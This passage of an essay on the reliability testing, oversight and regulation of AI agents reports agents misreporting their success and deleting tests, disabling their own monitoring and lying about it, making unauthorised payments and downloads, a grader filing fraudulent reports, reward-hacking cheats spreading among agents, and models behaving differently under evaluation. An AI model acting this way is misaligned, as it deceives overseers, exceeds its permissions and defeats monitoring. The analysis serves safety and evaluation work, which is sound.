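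Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem that the programmers solved, so the experiment does not show that voting is useless or that failures overlap as much in every set of programs. Interest in the method has revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

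Language models probably have more in common than those programmers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The overlap is also larger among more accurate models. So as models improve and make fewer mistakes, a second model becomes less useful for finding the ones that remain.

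*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The shared errors explain this shortfall better than the weaker models do, because 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time but failed independently would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

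Language models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. None of these figures can be used directly in the table above, because none measures the share of missed errors with a common cause. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that any two large language models err independently, even if they come from rival companies.

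A company can reduce the overlap in failures by checking an agent's work against something other than another model's opinion. An accountant's agent, for example, could be checked against the bank statement, which shares no training data with it. But testing cannot make it certain that components fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

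### Which remedies need people

Retries, votes, AI checkers and machine-checked proofs need only computing power, so a company can apply them to any number of tasks. Machine-checked proofs have the further advantage that the checker follows fixed logical rules, so it does not make the same mistakes as a language model. That is why independent mathematicians could confirm Alpöge's long proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he announced it. As such proofs become easier to write, developers can protect more software this way.

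The checker, however, confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that appeared to solve all 34 of its remaining mathematical problems, but the automated check had accepted false proofs, which then spread through the agents' shared library. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people intended, and much office work has no formal statement at all. For example, a program can confirm that a company's books balance, but not that a lunch was a business expense.

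Human review can catch that kind of mistake. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their failures because a programmer reads the code before it takes effect. But review takes hours of skilled work. If checking an agent's eight-hour task takes an hour, one person can supervise about eight such tasks a day. At level 2, nobody reads each result.

A compromise is to review only the answers most likely to be wrong, such as the half in which the agent has least confidence. This works only if agents can tell which of their answers are doubtful, the ability that did not improve on GAIA. Reviewers also need to look at the work itself and not just the agent's summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent reported that it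 had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 sessions a day would get about 20 seriously misleading reports daily.

Safe stopping limits the damage when other checks fail. Aviation and nuclear engineers often give a system a reduced mode for when conditions become too uncertain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a version for AI tests in which an automated classifier detects when a model is trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The blocking can expand without more staff, but someone has to deal with each alert, and the original job remains undone. Too many false alarms would bring back the labour the agent was supposed to save.

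Undoing an agent's mistakes is less expensive where it is possible. A company can keep backups, let agents work on copies and hold payments for a day before sending them, but it cannot recall confidential data once it has leaked. Restoring an agent in the middle of a task is harder than restoring a database, because the agent's plans and its understanding of the situation must be restored to the same point. Rabanser and colleagues list how to do this as an open research question.

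### Unintended actions disclosed in October 2026

Stopping or undoing an agent's actions depends on noticing them in time, and the 2026 record on this is poor. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them dating from May or June. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

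AI checkers also failed. In the hospital case, an automated grader didn't consistently flag what the model had done, and marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect. On 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a grader misses cheating during training, the model is rewarded for it and cheats more often afterwards.

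ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two further cases. One agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed a monitoring component and then falsely told the user that it had not. Both had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a monitor cannot be an independent check on an agent that can change it.

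Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude during tests and work inside the company. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and obtained data it should not have accessed. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified, and the company judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible safeguard for tests, but it would not work for agents that need web access to do their jobs, such as filing tax returns.

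These disclosures give no failure rate, since neither company says how many tasks went well. Many of the cases also arose in testing, where agents may behave worse than they do for customers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its belief about the test's purpose did matter, since a correct description improved its behaviour and a wrong one made it worse. This is a good reason not to treat the October cases as typical of daily use. Zhang's 2% does come from real sessions, though, and that rate would be far too high for unsupervised accounting.

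### Cheating that spreads among agents

The redundancy calculations assume that one agent's failure does not affect the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can read each other's work, running 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

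In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record was empty, adding one sentence to the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

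Catching the cheats did not stop agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the standards of the checkers in the table. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, almost always one marked as rejected. The record may have partly made cheating seem allowed and partly taught agents how to do it, because it showed them the only kind of code that passed.

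Cheating also spread from one planted cheater through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

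The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Training may explain this, although Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5 in a different setting.

The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting. Every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that undesired behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents in one real incident, but that it is unclear how strong the effect was, because the agents that found the others' messages were probably already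 looking for ways to cheat.

Companies that run many agents can take two fairly easy precautions. Agents that check each other's work should not see each other's verdicts before giving their own, and rejected work should be deleted from the shared record, not just labeled. Vaid did not test deletion directly, but in one experiment, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents that had never seen a cheat.

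## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A company that has surrounded its agents with votes, checks and backups still has to find out how often the whole system fails, which it can do by running the system many times and counting the failures. A few hundred runs are enough to support a claim of 99% success. No affordable test before release is long enough to demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft designers aim for, so people accept systems built to that standard partly on other grounds. The testing needed for an AI accountant that works unsupervised (level 2) would fall somewhere in between. Testers would need some tens of person-years to show that its serious errors are rare, and they would have to repeat much of that work for every new kind of task and every new model.

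### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose an agent makes a serious error on a share p of its tasks, and one task has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through n tasks without a serious error is (1 − p)^n. After n clean tasks, a tester wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, testers rule out any p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, and call the result 95% confidence. The largest p that remains satisfies

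(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

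The rule gives the shortest possible test because it assumes no failures. With one failure, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to 6.3/n. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt should also build a system about ten times as reliable as it hopes to claim. A system that fails at exactly the target rate passes the test only 5% of the time. At half the target rate it passes 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the target rate 74%.

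Showing that an agent succeeds on 99% of day-long tasks takes 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 3,000. METR had 228 tasks until this autumn, too few for either test, but a well-funded laboratory could commission enough to show ordinary success rates like these.

### Cars, aircraft and accounts

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

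Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. This requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to test because deaths would be rarer. Injury rates can be tested with much less driving. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

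Aviation's usual target is far lower, at one in a billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy an airliner. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours, and designers divide this by 100 because they assume that about 100 different failures could each cause an accident. To show a rate that low, by the rule of three, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. A million copies running at once would need about four months.

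Nobody has set an equivalent number for office work. Suppose an accountant's clients would accept one serious error in 100,000 tasks. An agent that did 40 tasks a day would make one about every ten years. Showing that an agent is this reliable takes 300,000 tasks without a serious error, and somebody has to judge each one. At half an hour per task, the judging would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 person-years. Nine hundred reviewers could do it in a month. At $100 an hour it would cost $15 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing.

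The reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss half of the serious errors, finding none in 300,000 tasks supports only the claim that such errors occur in at most one task in 50,000. If they wrongly report an error for one task in a thousand, someone has to recheck 300 false alarms.

The table compares these targets with several others that the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini take from industry in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) and in a later article. A "demand" is an occasion on which a safety system has to act.

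| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 99% success on a task | 300 tasks |
| Best rate UK nuclear guidance let anyone assume for safety software: 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Office agent: 1 serious error in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 tasks |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant: 1 failure in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| US drivers: 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
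| Airliner: 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Control processor for urban trains: 1 failure in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours |

### Why better statistics do not help much

Two papers published in 1993 explain why engineers who hoped for a way round these numbers did not find one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one unit would wait, on average, more than a million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 units, the wait would still be 114 years.

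They then considered whether a tester could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from how it improves as programmers fix its bugs. They fitted a model of this improvement to six real programs and used it to calculate how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Debugging is slow because the frequent bugs show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with thousands of such faults can still fail quite often,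 even though each one is harmless in practice.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the limit in a form that needs no convention about 95%. Somebody who begins with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it this chance of running for a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first have seen a billion. Littlewood and Strigini revisit this argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They stand by it but deny that they ever set a fixed limit on how much reliability can be shown, though many readers had assumed they did. How much can be shown depends on the kind of system and on how much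 testing people will pay for.

Butler and Finelli found that testing can show a system meets even extreme targets if the system makes decisions rarely but testers can run it quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that makes ten decisions a second needs over a million years of testing, but a system that makes one a day needs about 16 months and one that makes one a month needs 16 days. AI office agents are much more like the systems that decide rarely. A firm files one annual tax return, but a laboratory with enough computers could have an agent prepare thousands in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For an AI accountant, this checking takes up nearly all of the 75 person-years.

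### Ways to manage with less testing

Testers usually start with some opinion of a system's safety, and evidence from before a test can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that RAND's 275 million miles would fall to 69 million for someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. That confidence is hard to justify, and a developer's good record gives little support for it. If a method has produced n safe systems out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that observer should still put the chance that the next is unsafe at one in twelve.

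Expensive analysis can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first control system was certain to destroy it. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that costly studies supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

Designers can instead rely less on the software. Under the UK nuclear guidance in the table, plants could not count on any program to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so they had separate protections as well. A firm could do the same with an agent that pays bills. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous payment once in 10,000 tasks, and a spending limit at the bank fails to stop such a payment once in 10,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, a ruinous payment gets through once in 100 million tasks. Testing the combination directly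 would take 300 million tasks, but testing each part separately takes only 30,000 trials. As with AI checkers, the assumption of independence may be wrong, but a fixed limit in ordinary code has much less in common with a language model than a second language model does.

Mathematical proof can replace testing for some parts of a system. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Proof tools are much better now, but a proof still covers only the formal statement being proved.

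Simulation lets developers run many trials quickly. A laboratory can invent a company, complete with invoices, and have an agent close its accounts ten thousand times overnight. AI can write many of the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they said the doubt then moves to whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the answers are marked correctly. If the invented invoices are tidier than real ones, we would learn little from a million of them about how the agent would handle a shop's disorganised receipts.

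The remaining option is to release the system gradually and use each stage as evidence for the next. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much confidence this justifies. If an operator is 92% sure at the start that a system has no dangerous fault, then after any period without a mishap, the operator can be 95% confident of completing five times as much further operation without one. A steadily growing fleet completes that further operation sooner, so a year without mishaps justifies this confidence for about the next 17 months.

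Gradual release is probably the most realistic route for AI agents, but Bishop and colleagues' calculation doesn't directly apply to them. They doubt that anyone could be as sure of a complex machine learning system as the calculation requires, and they recommend the method for such systems only during the early period of use. A single mishap eliminates the confidence, and the calculation assumes that the system stays unchanged during use. Early users bear the risk that the system is worse than the operator believed.

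### Why a general system is harder to test than an aircraft

All of these methods assume that the tests resemble the work the system will do. Engineers can list most of the conditions an aircraft's flight computer will meet, but an AGI has no fixed list of uses, and its failure rate depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in a million ordinary bookkeeping entries, but once in a hundred when a transaction crosses a border. If one test task in 10,000 crosses a border, testers will measure about two errors per million tasks. At an importing firm where one task in a hundred crosses a border, the same agent will make about a hundred errors per million. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another, and no general method has appeared since for AI agents.

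Testing AI once on each of the more than 800 occupations in the US government's classification would take over 60,000 person-years, at 75 person-years each. Setting only one target per occupation understates the work, since an accountant alone does dozens of different tasks. The world has enough skilled people for this, but no company has hired anything like that number to mark AI work. Developers will probably start with a few valuable jobs and rely on people to check the AI's work in the others.

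When a model changes, the existing evidence is about the old version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* how an old system's record can count towards a replacement that people believe to be better. According to Bishop and colleagues, this is simple if engineers can show convincingly that the change has not reduced safety. They can often do so for a small software correction. It is much harder for a newly trained model, because training alters behaviour everywhere at once, and a model that is better on average may be worse at something its users depend on. Firms can avoid the problem by keeping an old model for years, as airlines keep old flight computers, but they then give up the improvements in newer models.

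Public tests also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the scoring programs that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Even when the test was new, a perfect score could have shown only that the failure rate was below 0.6%, which is 600 times the accountant's target. Showing that a model meets that target would take hundreds of thousands of tasks that no model has seen, and the test's owners would have to keep them secret or replace them after use.

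A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Language models can recognise tests without being deliberately programmed to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that the best models of the time could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models don't always behave better in tests. The six that Hsu and Arnesen compared did worse in safety tests than in real use. More test runs don't solve the problem, because even 300,000 of them would only measure how the model behaves in tests. Testers can avoid it by judging a random sample of the system's real work, but only if somebody is already using the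 system.

### Outcomes that take years: the Swedish mammography trial

For some work, nobody can tell right away whether an answer is right. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer may not show itself until months or years later. In April 2021, researchers in Sweden began a trial that randomly assigned women to one of two kinds of screening. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, AI assessed each scan first, then two radiologists read the scans it rated riskiest and one radiologist read each of the rest. The trial had enrolled about 106,000 women by December 2022.

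In 2023 the researchers reported that AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The most important measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. This took longer because the researchers had to follow every woman for two years and then collect and analyse the records. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman enrolled. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Fewer than two women in a thousand had one, so even this very large trial had fewer than 200 cases to compare.

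The trial is strong evidence for that AI system when used alongside radiologists. By the time the results came out, the system was almost five years old, and a hospital buying a newer one had to decide how much of the result still applied. The trial also tested a level 1 arrangement, with at least one radiologist reading every scan, so removing the radiologist would require another trial. Accounting has a milder form of the same delay, since a tax authority may not question a return until years after it is filed.

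### Seventeen years of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the fullest example so far of a machine that had to be shown to work in an open and dangerous setting without human supervision. Google started its project in 2009. By the end of 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with trained staff ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison which found that this was too little driving to draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths.

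Company leaders were much more confident than the evidence justified, and their predictions did not come true on time. In 2016 the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

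Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after the project began. Most of its American rivals had left the business or were about to leave. Uber, whose test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, sold its driverless unit in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had financed, closed in 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

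Waymo kept operating, and its record is now impressive. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
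| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, luck could have affected the estimate, but not enough to change the conclusion. By standard statistical methods, the true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%.

Critics question whether the comparison is fair because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo could beat it and still be worse than a sober person in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addresses the age of the cars, though it did not isolate sober drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, so the age of the cars is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

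Another objection is that Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark upward because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The five areas have almost no snow, and the analysis leaves out freeways. It also pools results from several years of software, which could make it hard to notice for a while if a recent version was worse. Waymo's staff also advise the cars remotely in unusual situations.

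Some of these points limit where the result applies, but none overturns it for city streets in warm places. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a safety researcher at the University of Michigan, as saying that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. Its fleet, which drives more than four million miles a week, passed RAND's 275 million miles in July 2026. But RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies along the way, and Waymo's comparison counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. One such crash was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

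A good average can also hide particular weaknesses. In late 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and some did so after a software update meant to prevent it. That December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Human drivers would have coped in different ways, some of them badly, but the cars all run the same software, so they got stuck together. A count of crashes per mile does not measure this kind of correlated failure.

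By early 2026 Waymo carried passengers in about ten of the nearly 400 metropolitan areas in the United States, and its safety comparison covered five. Companies such as Baidu run similar services in China. Seventeen years after Google began working on self-driving cars, most of the world's cities still don't have them, even though they drive more safely than people in the places where they work.

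### Where the comparison with AGI holds and where it fails

Waymo gathered most of its evidence very late. Between April and June 2026 its cars drove about 50 million miles, nearly forty times as many as Google's had driven in the project's first six years. Evidence about AI agents will probably build up the same way, slowly while people supervise every task and then quickly once the first unsupervised service is large. The date that service starts therefore matters more than the length of the test. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the size of the improvement. Waymo could show a difference in serious crashes with a few hundred million miles because the difference was very large. An AI accountant only slightly better than a human one would need a far longer record to show it.

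AI agents should progress faster than self-driving cars did. A developer needs only computers to make a million copies of an agent, and can test it on old files without endangering anyone. Many office mistakes can be undone. Most importantly, people already use AI for a great deal of work that they check themselves, much as Google's staff supervised its self-driving cars from the driver's seat. If a million accountants each correct one AI draft a day, they judge 300,000 tasks in a morning. Few firms record these corrections in a way that distinguishes serious errors from changes of wording, but they could start doing so fairly cheaply.

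The cars' safety was easier to measure than the reliability of office agents. A crash is easy to recognise, US rules require companies to report it, and decades of police records show how often human drivers crash. There is no comparable record of how often human accountants make serious errors, so someone would have to measure that before anyone could say that the AI makes fewer. Driving is also a single job, so Waymo's miles in Phoenix are some evidence of how safely its cars will drive in Los Angeles. An agent's clean record in bookkeeping is much weaker evidence of how reliably it will handle employment law.

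Testing therefore need not prevent level 2 by 2040 for office work with quick, recognisable results. Work whose results appear late leaves much less time for testing. If agents become reliable enough for such work in the mid-2030s, and each trial then takes as long as the Swedish one, the first results will arrive around 2040 and describe models that are by then five years old.

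## Approval, standards and liability before and after release

After testers count an agent's failures, someone has to decide whether the number is acceptable. For most office software, the seller and buyer decide without needing official approval. Medical software needs a regulator's approval, and although the review usually takes months, collecting the evidence for it can take years. Existing and proposed rules would probably delay unsupervised AI (level 2) by less than a year in most office work and by several years in parts of medicine. A pause of five years or more could delay much of level 2 until after 2040.

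### The developer and its outside evaluators

The developer is the first to decide whether to release a model, and sometimes it holds one back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Outside evaluators used to see a model only shortly before release, or not at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the finished model does not cover. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

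Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in preset categories such as customer data and model architecture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

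METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large result of an arrangement that let evaluators freely state their main conclusions about risk but let Anthropic redact evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Deeper access probably improves the conclusions, but outsiders can check less of the reasoning.

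Reviews are also slow compared with the pace of model progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after that date, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

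OpenAI chose four evaluators and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on the work |
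|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
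| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it is not getting that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

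These evaluators influence a release mainly through their reports. They look for deception and loss of control, so a favorable report would not show that an agent completes tax returns correctly. Evaluation capacity is also limited. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. $2 billion would pay for about 130 tests like the $15 million one for an AI accountant, far too few to cover every occupation.

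### General AI law in Europe, America and China

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that sell AI for these uses will have to manage its risks, keep logs and let people oversee it effectively. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028.

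Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft didn't reach public consultation until that October. At that point, the standards bodies were aiming to finish around the end of 2026. Without the standards, a company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may disagree.

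Even so, the Act will block few products before release. For most high-risk uses, the company does its own assessment, and ordinary bookkeeping is not on the high-risk list. The oversight duty does not rule out level 2 either, because somebody must be able to understand and stop the system but need not read every result.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals of early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

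- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), relied on audits and incident reports under uniform national rules. The revised one leaves stronger state laws in place.

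Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does, so some American releases already need informal permission. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

China has had a formal pre-release process for longer. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess a generative AI service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. This typically takes several months. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The tests mostly check for forbidden content. Under official guidance, the sample should contain at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable, so passing doesn't show that failures are rare. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt.

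### Medicine: approval for one use at a time

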